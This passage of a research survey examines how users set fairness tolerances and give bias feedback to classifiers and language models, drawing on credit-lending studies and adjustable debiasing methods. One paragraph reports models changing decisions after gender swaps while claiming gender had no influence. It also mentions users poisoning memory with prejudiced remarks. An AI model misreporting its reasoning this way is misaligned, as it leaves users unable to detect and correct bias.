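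He et al. had already warned that a malicious user could reverse their training penalty so that the model keeps the most biased words. Majumder et al. assume that users will not give adversarial feedback. They monitored participants and discarded any such feedback before calculating results. They concede that real users could make a prediction more biased, and they recommend that monitoring agencies stop people from doing so.

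The researchers do not report how much feedback they discarded or how they identified it. This is a serious omission in a study of subjective tolerance, because someone who sincerely accepts more influence of gender than the researchers do may look like a saboteur. If the researchers removed such people's comments, the results overstate how much ordinary feedback reduces bias.

Majumder and colleagues propose storing feedback in future versions so users don't have to repeat it, but hostile comments would then persist too. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar risk in *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*. They simulated 100 exchanges between a user and language models that remember past conversations. In up to 30% of the exchanges, the user worked a prejudice into an ordinary question, for instance by blaming a setback on some group's supposed faults.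 At intervals, the researchers asked the models to make decisions, such as how to rank salaries, about people who differed only in a sensitive attribute.

The differences between groups grew over time for several models. The larger open models changed most, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash remained fairly stable. In about 70% of the combinations, remarks about one attribute also increased bias on another.

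A standing instruction to remain neutral helped little. With one memory system, the spread in DeepSeek-V3.1's average scores for different groups, on a scale of 0 to 100, grew by 2.31 points without the instruction and 2.21 with it. The growth fell to 1.05 points when Ma and colleagues had a separate copy of the model, without the memory, label suspicious memories before the main model used them.

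The simulated user was making prejudiced remarks, not correcting an output. But a version of InterFair with a memory would have to tell sincere corrections from prejudiced ones, and users would write both in ordinary sentences. Ma and colleagues' auditor labels a memory when the level of suspicion exceeds a preset value, so a developer has to choose a threshold here too.

### Plain-language feedback to newer models

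Users of a chatbot can tell it directly that an answer is unfair, without a parser or word scores, and some already do. In *User-Driven Value Alignment*, Fan, Pei and Xiao (2024) analysed 77 social media posts about discriminatory statements by AI companions, which are chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. They also interviewed 20 experienced users, and identified seven strategies users tried, including gentle persuasion and anger.

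The effect of such feedback depends heavily on its wording. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with InterFair, tested seven models on questions that the text did not answer, such as which of two people is productive, one who jogs after work or one who uses a wheelchair. The table shows how often two of the models avoided the stereotyped answer.

| Instruction | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 |
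|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 52.4% |
| Warning about bias | 56.5% | 52.6% |
| Recheck the answer for bias | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Think step by step to avoid bias | 92.5% | 82.8% |

The warning, which is probably closest to what an ordinary user would write, made almost no difference to Llama 3.1. It worked much better in longer conversations, where GPT-4o mini's share of unbiased answers rose from 66.3% to 93.6%. On average, instructions reduced bias more than retraining did. The scores for the wheelchair question are somewhat generous because Xu and colleagues also counted answers that reversed the stereotype as unbiased, even when the text gave no grounds for choosing either person.

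Guided revision has also done well in newer tests. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) turned five psychological techniques for reducing prejudice in people into instructions for language models. Revising a model's answers with these instructions, with or without extra training, achieved a better average rank than eleven other debiasing methods. In both projects, however, researchers wrote the instructions and decided what counted as bias. A user's comment may be vaguer, and the user may want a different result.

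The source of the feedback also seems to matter. In *Intent-Aware Self-Correction for Mitigating Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), models wrote the feedback, and a model's answers improved more when a different model criticised them than when the model criticised them itself.

Plain instructions have been less successful on the biographies that InterFair used. As noted earlier, an instruction to be fair widened Llama 3.2's gender gap. When Lin and colleagues tried the same approach with Llama 3.1, accuracy rose slightly, from 72.4% to 73.7%, but the overall gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions also grew, from 6.05 to 7.30 points. A user who gave this instruction and saw a few more correct answers might wrongly conclude that the model had become fairer.

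Language models also make it harder for users to correct a model's reasons. InterFair's classifier receives only the words in its task rationale, so removing a word from the rationale removes it from the prediction. A language model's decision can depend on things its explanation leaves out. *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?* (2026) tested models on dilemmas before and after swapping the genders of the people involved. The models often changed their decision after the swap while reporting that gender had no influence, so a user reading the explanation would see no gender influence to correct.

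The same difficulty affects tools that let people edit a model's reasoning. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that displays the reasoning as a tree of topics, so users can delete unwanted considerations or add missing ones before the model answers. In a study with 16 people, the prototype helped them catch errors and steer the response. It is probably the closest modern counterpart to InterFair, but the study was not about fairness, and deleting gender from the tree would not necessarily stop the model from using it.

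One alternative is to remove the information before the model decides. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares instructions such as "IGNORE all gender and race information" with having a model rewrite the case to omit gender and race. The rewriting request covers only explicit mentions, so it has the same weakness as the rewritten biographies described earlier.

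Another approach is to replace the model's hidden reasoning with a formula that people can edit. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to a language model's estimates of how likely an outcome is under many combinations of factors. Each factor gets a coefficient, and setting it to zero removes that factor's direct effect. In the paper's loan example, excluding credit history raises one applicant's chance of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. A language model that is told to ignore a factor may still use it. However, factors that correlate with the excluded one stay in the formula. Lay users may also struggle to edit coefficients, since lay participants in InterFair's pilot were confused by a choice between High and Low.

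*FairAgent* (2025) describes a tool in which a language model helps with such technical choices. Users upload a dataset, and the tool suggests fairness metrics and a way to reduce bias, which they can accept, change or replace. This gives them a say in decisions that InterFair leaves to the developer. But users who cannot judge the suggestions will probably accept them, making the language model's choices the default.

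## Credit rating, where lay people set their own thresholds

The InterFair study left open how much bias each participant would accept. Luo and colleagues asked people this directly in *I think this is fair*, which appeared at a human-computer interaction conference in April 2026. Participants with no training in AI examined a credit model, chose the attributes it should not discriminate on, chose a metric for each and then set a tolerance. Because they could not change the model, the study shows what thresholds people ask for, but not whether they would be happier with a model that met them.

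### The task

Luo and colleagues recruited 30 people through social media and university channels and met each in person for nearly two hours. The participants worked with German Credit, an older standard research dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, with amounts in Deutschmarks. It describes each applicant by 20 features, such as age, gender, savings, the purpose of the loan and whether the applicant registered a telephone. A simple statistical model labelled each applicant as good or bad credit. It was right for 76% of the 200 test applicants whom participants could inspect.

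Participants first selected and ranked the features that mattered for fairness. For each feature, they then picked one of eight metrics or described their own, and set a tolerance between 0 and 100%, where 0 meant accepting no unfairness. At the end they could change their ranking. The software showed explanations of every metric in words, charts and individual cases, and a researcher sat with participants to answer questions about how the software worked.

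The results cover only 26 of the 30 participants. The other four wanted the model to use whatever features best showed whether someone could afford the loan, and did not ask whether its decisions were equal across groups. One remarked that a bank does not act "on the basis of morality only". Leaving these four out makes the remaining answers easier to compare, but they are presumably the most willing to accept a gap between groups if ability to repay explains it. A lender that surveyed its own customers would have to count such people.

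### Which attributes people wanted to protect

Researchers who test fairness on these data usually look at age, gender and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. The participants each chose between one and 11 features, with an average of 6.15. Together they chose 19 of the 20 features, all except the amount of credit requested.

| Feature | Participants who chose it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Gender | 21 |
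| Foreign worker | 21 |
| Age | 20 |
| Telephone | 15 |
| Dependents | 12 |
| Purpose of the loan | 10 |

No fixed list of attributes would have suited every participant. Five left out gender, so any list that included it would go beyond what they asked for. Eight ranked something other than gender, age or foreign-worker status first. A list limited to legally protected attributes would omit the telephone, which more than half of the participants chose.

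Explaining the concern about telephones, one participant called it "nonsense" that leaving a phone number had become a data point. Nine people worried that features of this kind reveal too little about an applicant's finances. That is largely a complaint about accuracy, which might be resolved with a better model. Someone who thinks a bank should not judge people by their gender would object even if gender predicted repayment perfectly. The 15 votes for the telephone may well mix these two objections. If so, a system that treated them all as requests for equal treatment would misread some of them.

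Ten of the 26 participants changed their ranking after working with the metrics. Nine reordered their features, and one replaced credit history with age. Most of the changes were small, but they came after less than an hour's work on average. An interface that asks users which attributes they consider sensitive only at sign-up would miss these changes.

An earlier study that Majumder and colleagues cite in InterFair also found disagreement about attributes. In *A Human-in-the-loop Framework...*, Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2019) asked 90 online workers about courts that use an algorithm to predict reoffending. Most firmly believed that a defendant's race should not affect the decision and that previous convictions could, but the workers were divided over gender and age.

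The same people then chose which defendant in each of 25 pairs deserved more leniency. On average, their choices favoured non-white defendants and women, although most had just said that race was irrelevant and a smaller majority had said the same of gender. Liberals gave race a fairly large weight, while conservatives gave it almost none. Younger respondents favoured young defendants, and older respondents slightly favoured older ones.

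Some respondents may have wanted to make up for unequal treatment elsewhere, or may not have followed their own rule. Either way, the attributes a person ticks on a form may be a poor guide to the decisions she will consider fair. The sample was younger and more liberal than the American population. Yaghini and colleagues do not recommend settling moral questions by averaging the opinions of online workers.

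### Nobody chose equal approval rates

The 26 participants in the credit study produced 128 feature-metric pairs. They chose counterfactual fairness most often (31 times), followed by metrics of their own (28) and equal opportunity (20). Nobody chose demographic parity, which Luo and colleagues describe as one of the measures experts use most. Twenty participants used different metrics for different features. Most of the metrics participants created combined existing ones, such as equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness.

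Lay people do not necessarily reject equal approval rates in general. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 85 people judged models for a hypothetical medical decision. They preferred equal outcomes when a model performed equally well for each group, or when they had no information about its performance. When performance differed, especially in a way that matched differences in the training data, they found it fairer to preserve the difference. The credit participants could look up each applicant's real credit rating, so they had a reason to consider more than raw approval rates. Users who know less about the people concerned might choose differently.

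The software tested counterfactual fairness, a popular choice, by changing only one field, such as age, and counting how often the decision stayed the same. As noted earlier, this does not meet the criterion of Kusner and colleagues. Eight participants wanted to remove the influence of irrelevant features, and many of them chose this metric for that purpose. A model that ignored the gender field but relied on features that correlate with gender would have passed this test.

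### How much unfairness they accepted

The table shows the average tolerance for the most common pairings. Equalized odds extends equal opportunity by also requiring equal approval rates among people who would not repay. Conditional statistical parity requires equal approval rates among people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as job type.

| Feature | Metric | People | Average tolerance |
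|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Counterfactual fairness | 5 | 6.00% |
| Telephone | Counterfactual fairness | 6 | 4.75% |
| Dependents | Conditional statistical parity | 3 | 3.50% |
| Foreign worker | Equalized odds | 5 | 3.20% |

Luo and colleagues write that their participants' thresholds "usually exceeded" those of experts. They mean that the thresholds were stricter, since the numbers are lower than both the customary 10% and the 20% that the American legal benchmark allows.

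Each of these averages comes from three to six people, and individual settings varied much more. For the home-made metrics, the paper reports a range from 0.5% to 40%. The 0.5% is the average of two people's settings for gender, 0% and 1%. The 40% came from one participant, who also accepted 40% for gender and for foreign-worker status. At least five of the 26 participants accepted 10% or more for most of the features they rated. Most participants were strict, but a default of 5% would have been far too strict for some and too loose for those who wanted zero.

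Participants in an earlier study by the same team were less strict. For *EARN Fairness*, published in 2025, Luo and colleagues asked 18 people without AI knowledge about the same credit data. In this study, the researchers chose the attributes (age, gender and foreign-worker status) in advance, and participants set one tolerance for a whole family of metrics. Their average tolerance for gaps between groups was 9.28%, close to the customary 10%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 30%, and half of the participants set 10% or more.

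Three participants ranked the same three metrics in the same order, but the gaps they accepted between subgroups, such as young women and older men, were 5%, 10% and 20%. Participants usually accepted larger gaps between subgroups than between whole groups, and four explained that more factors were involved. The two studies are too small to show why their averages differ. The difference may depend on whether people set a tolerance for one named feature or for fairness in general.

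People are not used to naming a percentage, but they can also reveal their tolerance by judging cases. Shah (2026) took this approach in *Elicited Adaptation*, using data from COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate the risk of reoffending. Thirty Black and 30 white respondents each judged whether the difference in risk scores was acceptable for 200 pairs of similar defendants. Shah then estimated the size of the difference that each respondent was as likely to accept as to reject. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median was 3.9 points among Black respondents and 6.3 among white respondents.

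People differed widely within each panel. Shah also calculated a stricter cut-off for each respondent, below which they accepted at least 90% of the gaps. The middle half of the Black respondents had cut-offs between 2 and 10 points, and the middle half of the white respondents between 3.5 and 17.8. The difference between the two panels could easily be due to chance. The panels also judged different sets of defendants, so even a clear difference might have come from the cases rather than the respondents.

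The medians are close to the averages in the credit study, but this is modest support at best, because Shah measured gaps between two people's risk scores, while the credit participants mostly set tolerances for changed decisions or for gaps between groups.

### What the participants did not have to pay

In the credit study, Luo and colleagues did not tell participants whether the model would rate them as good or bad credit. This kept self-interest out of their answers, but it also meant they could choose a lower threshold without accepting a less accurate model, a higher interest rate or a greater chance of refusal. Thirteen people left some room for unfairness, and some began by asking for perfection but relented when they considered what was practical. They had to guess what was practical, because the software did not let them retrain the model and see the result.

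Only one of the 18 participants in *EARN Fairness* mentioned a trade-off with accuracy when explaining his thresholds. He accepted 17% for groups and 32% for subgroups, which made him one of the most lenient. One person is weak evidence, but it would be easy to test whether others become more lenient once they see how much accuracy is lost at each threshold.

Enforcing the respondents' limits may reduce accuracy only slightly. Shah trained risk models with a penalty for treating similar defendants differently. When he lowered the permitted gap from 10 points to the respondents' medians of 3.9 and 6.3, the share of similar pairs that exceeded the respondents' limits fell from 22.1% to 3.4%, and accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.2%.

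Shah also met the limits with an even simpler change, which was to move every score from the original model nine-tenths of the way towards 50, so that a score of 80 became 53. This shrank the gaps between defendants enough that none of the tested pairs broke the limits. But every defendant stayed on the same side of 50, so the model's decisions did not change, and its risk estimates got worse. A user who set a strict tolerance for score gaps could therefore get a model that fully complied but left the people she was worried about no better off.

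The comparison with experts is also weaker than it looks. No experts took part in either credit study. Luo and colleagues took the 10% and 20% figures from the literature, where the 20% refers to a ratio of approval rates, and none of the 26 participants asked for equal approval rates.

A 5% tolerance also means different things on different metrics. On the software's version of counterfactual fairness, changing the chosen field may alter the decision for up to 10 of the 200 applicants. On equal opportunity, the approval rates of good borrowers in two groups may differ by up to five points. A model that gives the gender field almost no weight can easily meet the tolerance on counterfactual fairness and miss it badly on equal opportunity. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the percentages may not be comparable, and suggest rescaling every metric to run from 0 to 1. That would give the metrics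 the same end points, but it would not make a gap of 0.05 equally serious, or equally hard to achieve, on each of them.

### Why 200 applicants cannot settle a 5% tolerance

Suppose a participant wants approval rates for men and women to differ by no more than five points. The test set has 200 applicants, say 140 men and 60 women, and the model approves about 70% of them. If p is the approval rate and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, the standard error of the gap between them is:

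SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

SE = √(0.7 × 0.3 × (1/140 + 1/60)) = 0.071

The gap measured in such a sample will typically differ from the true gap by about seven points, which is more than the five-point tolerance. If the model treated men and women exactly alike, the measured gap would exceed five points in nearly half of all samples of this size. If the true gap were ten points, the model would pass more than a fifth of the time.

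The actual test set was a little more informative. It contained 145 men and 55 women, and the model approved 124 (85.5%) of the men and 46 (83.6%) of the women. This gap of 1.9 points is within the tolerance for these 200 people, but a bank wants to know how the model will treat future applicants. The standard error is 5.7 points, so with the usual 95% margin, the true gap could be anything from 13 points in favour of men to nine in favour of women.

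More refined metrics divide the sample into smaller groups. For conditional statistical parity, the software could compare men and women who had been employed for about the same time. Among applicants who were unemployed or had worked for less than a year, the model approved 17 of 23 men (74%) and 16 of 20 women (80%). The gap is six points, so the model fails a 5% tolerance. If it had approved one more man, the gap would have been under two points and the model would have passed. With only 20 women in the group, a single decision changes their approval rate by five points.

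Equalized odds had the lowest average tolerance in the table, 3.2%, and is especially hard to check because it requires a separate comparison among applicants who would not repay. If there are 60 such applicants, 42 in one group and 18 in the other, and the model approves half of them, the standard error of the gap in approval rates is about 14 points.

The 95% margin narrows slowly as the sample grows. With the same proportions as in the first calculation, a bank would need about 1,500 applicants to bring it down to five points, and nearly 10,000 to bring it down to two. A large lender has that many applicants, but a small lender may not, and a customer who wants to check the threshold she has set does not.

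Counterfactual fairness is easier to check because it compares each applicant with an altered copy of the same applicant. If about 5% of decisions change, the standard error with 200 applicants is 1.5 percentage points, so these data could test the strict tolerances for age and telephone reasonably well. However, the software's version of this metric misses indirect influence.

In *EARN Fairness*, participants moved a slider to set their tolerance, and the software coloured each metric green if the measured value was inside it and red if it was outside. With such a display, a difference of one applicant can change a metric from green to red. A display that allowed for sampling error, as the tests of Tang and colleagues do, could use a third colour when the sample is insufficient to tell whether the true value is inside the tolerance.

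The slider also let participants watch the colours change while they decided what to tolerate, so they could set the tolerance to get the verdict they wanted. Jafta and colleagues want to rule out this risk. Asking for the tolerance before showing the results would fix this, although some participants may have needed the results to understand what a given percentage meant.

### Negotiating a shared standard

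A bank normally runs one model for all its customers, so it cannot give each of them a separate limit on the gap between men and women. In the second half of *EARN Fairness*, Luo and colleagues therefore divided the 18 participants into three teams of six and asked each team to choose or define a metric that every member would approve. They put people with similar preferences in different teams. One person did not turn up, so the third team had five members. Each team had an hour, and the researchers stayed out of the discussion.

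The first team voted to drop the least popular metrics, which left conditional statistical parity and counterfactual fairness with three supporters each. One member objected that group metrics could give credit to one of two people with the same income merely because she belonged to a disadvantaged group. Another replied that he would choose individual fairness only if he were selfish. The team decided to use conditional statistical parity as the main test and counterfactual fairness to review complaints.

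In the second team, everyone explained their choices in turn and nobody changed their mind. A vote failed because the members would accept only a unanimous result. They resolved the deadlock by combining metrics as well. Two members dominated the third team's debate, and the team reversed the order, putting counterfactual fairness first.

The last column of the table gives the tolerances for gaps between subgroups that the members had set on their own before the meeting.

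| Team | Agreement | Members' earlier tolerances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness | 2% to 25%, median 15% |
| 2 | Conditional statistical parity for subgroups, then counterfactual fairness and consistency | 0 to 30%, median 7.5% |
| 3 | Counterfactual fairness, then conditional statistical parity for subgroups | 0 to 32%, median 20% |

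(Consistency means that applicants with similar records receive the same decision.)

All three teams reached an agreement, but the agreements that Luo and colleagues report do not include a threshold. One member of the second team accepted no gap between subgroups and another accepted a gap of 30 points, so for almost any real model, they could agree on the metric and still disagree about whether the model passed. If each team had adopted its members' median threshold, a model with a 12-point gap would have satisfied the first and third teams but not the second.

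Combining metrics also postponed some of the disagreement. No team tested whether a model could meet its chosen combination, or decided what to do if improving one metric made the other worse. In that case the order of priority would matter, and the teams disagreed about it.

Some objections were dropped during the process. In her individual session, one participant warned that conditional statistical parity can hide bias, because age affects credit history and employment, and comparing only people with the same history overlooks this. She was the only one of the 18 to raise the point, which resembles Kusner and colleagues' argument about outcomes that result from unfair treatment. In the second team, she proposed conditional statistical parity to break the deadlock, and the final agreement does not mention her warning. The others may have persuaded her, or she may have wanted to end the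 stalemate.

Calculating a winner would avoid both deadlock and domination. Luo and colleagues tried giving three points to each person's favourite metric, two to the next and one to the third. Conditional statistical parity won with 36 points, ahead of consistency with 23 and counterfactual fairness with 21. However, half of the participants had put a metric of individual fairness first, and their votes were split between consistency and counterfactual fairness. The researchers are wary of solving a social disagreement with a formula. Yaghini and colleagues also found that the result can depend on the formula. They combined their respondents' judgments by two methods and got mostly similar weights, but one method gave previous convictions a much larger weight.

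Luo and colleagues suggest in the 2026 study that developers could set the threshold at the most common value or try to satisfy everyone's demands at once. The most common value is easy to find, but it ignores anyone who wants a stricter threshold, and the researchers concede that popular choices may reflect society's prejudices. Satisfying everyone can require much larger changes to the model than any one person wanted.

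In an example from Shah, four applicants, A, B, C and D, have scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One group of people considers A similar to B, and C similar to D, and accepts a gap of at most 1/6 within each pair. To satisfy them, the bank has to move each score by only 1/12. Another group considers B similar to C and accepts the same gap, which requires moving the scores of B and C by 1/12 each.

If the bank has to satisfy both groups, A and B, B and C, and C and D may each differ by at most 1/6. A and D can then be at most 1/2 apart. They were 1 apart before, so each has to move by 1/4. That is three times as far as either group required, and neither group had asked for A and D to be treated alike.

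## Changing a whole decision model to fit one person's view

Participants in the credit studies could say how much unfairness they accepted, but they could not change the model. Researchers have since tried two ways of letting people change it. One retrains the model on a person's judgements of individual decisions. The other trains a model once and gives it a setting that adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and fairness afterwards. Either can produce a model for one person, but a gap between groups depends on many decisions together. If a lender's staff each use their own model, the lender can end up with a gap that none of them chose.

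### Turning "unfair" into training data

In *Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (2023), Taka, Nakao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the credit studies, asked 58 people with no background in AI to judge loan decisions. The decisions came from an XGBoost model, which combines many small decision trees. It learned from 70,000 past loans in Home Credit, a public dataset that records which clients had difficulty repaying, and considered 49 features of each applicant. Each participant had 20 minutes to look through 1,000 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and change how much weight the model gave to each feature.

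XGBoost learns from examples with known outcomes, so the researchers turned each participant's mark into a training example. They added the application as an approval if the participant called its refusal unfair, and as a refusal if she called it fair. They also gave XGBoost her feature weights, which affect how likely it is to consider each feature while building a tree. A low weight for gender therefore makes the model use gender less often, but it doesn't reduce the use of features that correlate with gender.

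Nobody states a bias tolerance in this procedure. As with the votes for the telephone in the earlier credit study, a mark of "unfair" may reflect a concern about bias or about accuracy, and retraining treats both the same way.

### One shared model and 58 personal ones

Taka and colleagues trained one global model on everyone's pooled feedback. They also trained a personal model for each participant, retraining it from scratch each time they added another of that person's judgements. The table shows how the global model did on 30,000 other loans. The approval ratio compares the least and most favoured groups, as in IBM's tool, and 1 is ideal. The equal opportunity gap is in percentage points.

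| Measure | Original | Fair and unfair marks | Unfair marks only | Marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.59% | 66.11% | 64.95% | 65.53% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Equal opportunity gap, gender | 14 | 13 | 14 | 13 |
| Equal opportunity gap, marital status | 23 | 21 | 19 | 19 |
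| Equal opportunity gap, age | 39 | 38 | 38 | 38 |

Both measures improved slightly for all three attributes, but a gender ratio of 0.77 would still fall below the 0.80 default in IBM's tool. The measures for marital status improved most when the model learned only from unfair marks, and that version made about 490 more mistakes than the original on the 30,000 loans. Some other fairness measures got worse. For example, the gap between men and women in how often an approval was correct grew from about two points to three.

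The personal models changed less on average, and in different directions. About a quarter of participants worsened the approval ratio for gender. Almost all improved a third measure for gender, the average odds difference, which is the average of the two gaps that equalized odds covers, but most worsened it for age and marital status. Participants' own age, gender and ethnicity did not explain the differences.

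Many participants seem to have been thinking about something other than these attributes. Of the 49 people who adjusted any weights, 39 changed the weight of car ownership, more than for any other feature, and they cut it by 63% on average. Gender was changed by 28 people. The 22 who changed the weight of income raised it more than fourfold on average. Taka and colleagues suggest that some participants equated fairness with affordability, as did the four people whom Luo and colleagues left out of their credit results.

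As with InterFair, such differences of opinion make harmful feedback hard to filter out. Taka and colleagues consider ignoring "bad actors", people whose feedback consistently makes the model less fair, but point out that identifying them depends on the fairness metric.

### Showing people what their feedback did

Participants in the first study could not see how their feedback affected the model, so in a second study Taka and colleagues retrained a personal model for each of 66 new participants as they worked. The screen showed the model's accuracy, approval ratios and average odds differences, and participants could undo their last change. The personal models were smaller, each with 10,000 training loans and 1,000 test loans. Participants saw 100 applications and could mark decisions only as unfair.

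The researchers later pooled this feedback into a global model as well. The average odds differences are in percentage points.

| Measure | Original | Global, marks only | Global, marks and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.9% | 69.2% | 68.0% |
| Approval ratio, gender | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Approval ratio, marital status | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Approval ratio, age | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
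| Average odds difference, gender | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Average odds difference, marital status | 24 | 23 | 24 |
| Average odds difference, age | 34 | 39 | 42 |

Seeing the fairness numbers did not lead people to improve them overall. When the model learned from marks alone, fairness improved for marital status but worsened for gender and age. Taka and colleagues say the results for gender can still count as fair because the approval ratio stays above 0.8. That is true of the model trained on marks alone, but the ratio fell to 0.78 when feature weights were included. Feedback meant to make the model fairer therefore made it fail the common 80% test, which it had passed before.

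The global models also behaved differently from an average of the personal ones. The average odds difference for age fell from 34 points to about 32 in the personal models but rose to 39 or 42 in the global models. One likely reason is that everyone saw the applications in the same order, so many people judged the same ones. Pooling their marks repeats those applications in the training data, possibly with conflicting outcomes. The study also recorded only objections, so one participant's view that a decision was fair did not offset another's objection to it.

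The screen showed only group measures of fairness, which may also have been the wrong ones for many participants. Before starting, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not the law protects them, a view Taka and colleagues link to counterfactual fairness. Only 25 chose a statement about groups. Seventeen participants also complained of too much information or too little time, and the researchers recommend allowing at least an hour.

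An earlier method builds an explicit tolerance into personal models. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019) describes a study in which 43 undergraduates compared pairs of criminal defendants and picked out the pairs they thought deserved equal treatment. For each student, an algorithm then searched for the most accurate model whose predictions for the two defendants in each of those pairs differed by at most γ, a bias tolerance threshold. The researchers chose the values of γ without asking the students, and each new value required retraining the model.

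### A setting that works after training

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Debias Once*, avoid retraining by giving one neural network two complete sets of weights. (Weights are the numbers a network learns in training.) One set, ω₁, aims for accuracy and the other, ω₂, for fairness. At inference time, the user picks α between 0 and 1, and the network uses the mixture:

θ = (1 − α)ω₁ + αω₂

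If one connection has a weight of 2.0 in the first set and 0.4 in the second, then α = 0.25 gives 0.75 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.6. Raising α should narrow the gap between groups and increase errors.

Simply mixing two separately trained networks does not work. When Han and colleagues tried it, the error rate was high halfway between the two. They therefore train both sets together. For each small batch of examples, the software draws a random α, mixes the weights and adjusts both sets to reduce this loss:

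L = L_ce + αL_f + βL_reg

The first term, L_ce, penalises wrong predictions. L_f is the difference between the two groups' average scores. L_reg penalises the two sets of weights for being too similar, and β controls how strongly. When α is close to 0, L_f has little effect and training adjusts almost only ω₁. When α is close to 1, L_f has nearly its full effect and training adjusts almost only ω₂. Because α varies across the whole range during training, the mixtures in between also learn to predict well.

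The network needs twice the memory of an ordinary one and took 36% longer to train on average across four datasets, but training a separate network for every setting would require much more. In Han and colleagues' timing table for one employment dataset, the adjustable network takes 4.25 seconds to train and a single ordinary network takes 3.53. Separate networks for 100 settings would therefore take about 353 seconds, some 80 times as long as the adjustable network. Their text instead gives 3.53 seconds for the adjustable network and 425 for the separate networks, apparently because they swapped two figures.

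To check whether this speed reduces quality, Han and colleagues trained 20 separate networks, each with a different penalty on the gap. The tasks were to predict income or employment from American census data, and to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph attractive. In most tests, the adjustable network's curve of error against gap coincides with the curve for the separate networks. On some datasets, the adjustable network had settings with both fewer errors and a smaller gap than a network trained for accuracy alone.

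But α does not directly set a tolerance. A value of 0.5 does not limit the gap to any particular number of points, so someone who wants a gap of at most five points has to measure it at various settings first. The loss also compares average scores, which can be equal even when approval rates differ. Suppose every woman scores 0.6, half of the men score 0.9 and the other half score 0.3. Both averages are 0.6, so L_f is zero, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the bank approves all of the women and half of the men.

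Han and colleagues recognise that their model could make biased predictions in places that regulate fairness, and propose mixing the two sets of weights as a safeguard. This helps only if the user chooses a high enough α. A lender that wanted a minimum level of fairness would have to block low values of α.

### Setting the gap itself

A newer method, presented by Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, lets the user directly set δ, the largest permitted gap in approval rates between groups. After training, the software gives each group its own cut-off and searches for the smallest change that brings the gap within δ.

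Suppose men and women each make up half of a bank's applicants, and the model approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. If it approves too few women, the software might lower their cut-off to 40% and raise the men's to 60%. A smaller δ pushes the cut-offs further apart. The two cut-offs move by equal amounts when the groups are the same size; otherwise, the smaller group's cut-off moves further.

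Group-specific cut-offs are an old idea, and they often reduce accuracy more than building fairness into training does. Sakata and Fukuchi limit this drop in accuracy by training the model with the later adjustment in mind. Loosening δ from zero changes decisions for people whose scores lie between the strictest cut-off and the ordinary one. The training moves those scores towards the strictest cut-off, so a small relaxation corrects many of the decisions that strict equality had made less accurate.

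Sakata and Fukuchi compared methods by a score that rewards high accuracy and small gaps across a range of settings. On the celebrity photographs, their method scored 0.82, the same cut-offs without the special training scored 0.73, and a network that takes the setting as an extra input scored 0.61. Their method also beat both alternatives on the other three datasets. Two methods that need retraining for every setting scored higher on some datasets. They did not test the method of Han and colleagues. Training on the photographs took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for ordinary cut-offs, but changing δ afterwards took about a twentieth of a second.

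A user can understand δ more easily than α, but Sakata and Fukuchi's method needs each applicant's group when it makes the decision. In the bank example, the bank would approve a woman with a 45% chance of repaying and refuse a man with a 55% chance, which the law may forbid. Han and colleagues' network uses gender only during training. Sakata and Fukuchi's method also handles only two groups at a time. Because the software finds the cut-offs from a sample, the gap among new applicants may still exceed δ.

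### Two loan officers with different settings

Both methods make it practical to give every loan officer a personal setting. But a bank's overall gap depends on all of its officers.

Suppose, with invented figures, that officer A accepts no gap between men's and women's approval rates, and officer B accepts a gap of five percentage points. The model approves 40% of each group at A's setting, and 70% of men and 65% of women at B's. Both groups' rates differ between the officers because changing the setting can shift approval rates for everyone. As Han and colleagues raised α on the photographs, the average scores of both groups moved towards 0.5. Each officer handles 200 applications. The table compares an even division of the files with one in which most women apply at A's branch and most men at B's.

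| | Officer A | Officer B | Whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even division, women approved | 40 of 100 | 65 of 100 | 105 of 200 (52.5%) |
| Even division, men approved | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 110 of 200 (55%) |
| Uneven division, women approved | 64 of 160 | 26 of 40 | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Uneven division, men approved | 16 of 40 | 112 of 160 | 128 of 200 (64%) |

With an even division, the bank's gap is 2.5 points, which is more than officer A accepts. With the uneven division, it is 19 points, nearly four times officer B's higher limit. Both officers have kept to their own tolerance. The bank approves far fewer women because most of them met the officer who, under the chosen setting, approves fewer people of either sex.

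Federated learning trains one model across several organisations that keep their data private. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proves that fairness within each organisation does not generally make the whole fair. For a broad class of metrics, every organisation can have a gap of zero between groups while the overall gap is arbitrarily large. In the paper's example, one college department accepts 20% of both men and women and another accepts 80% of both. If 90% of the women apply to the first and 90% of the men to the second, the college accepts 26% of women and 74% of men.

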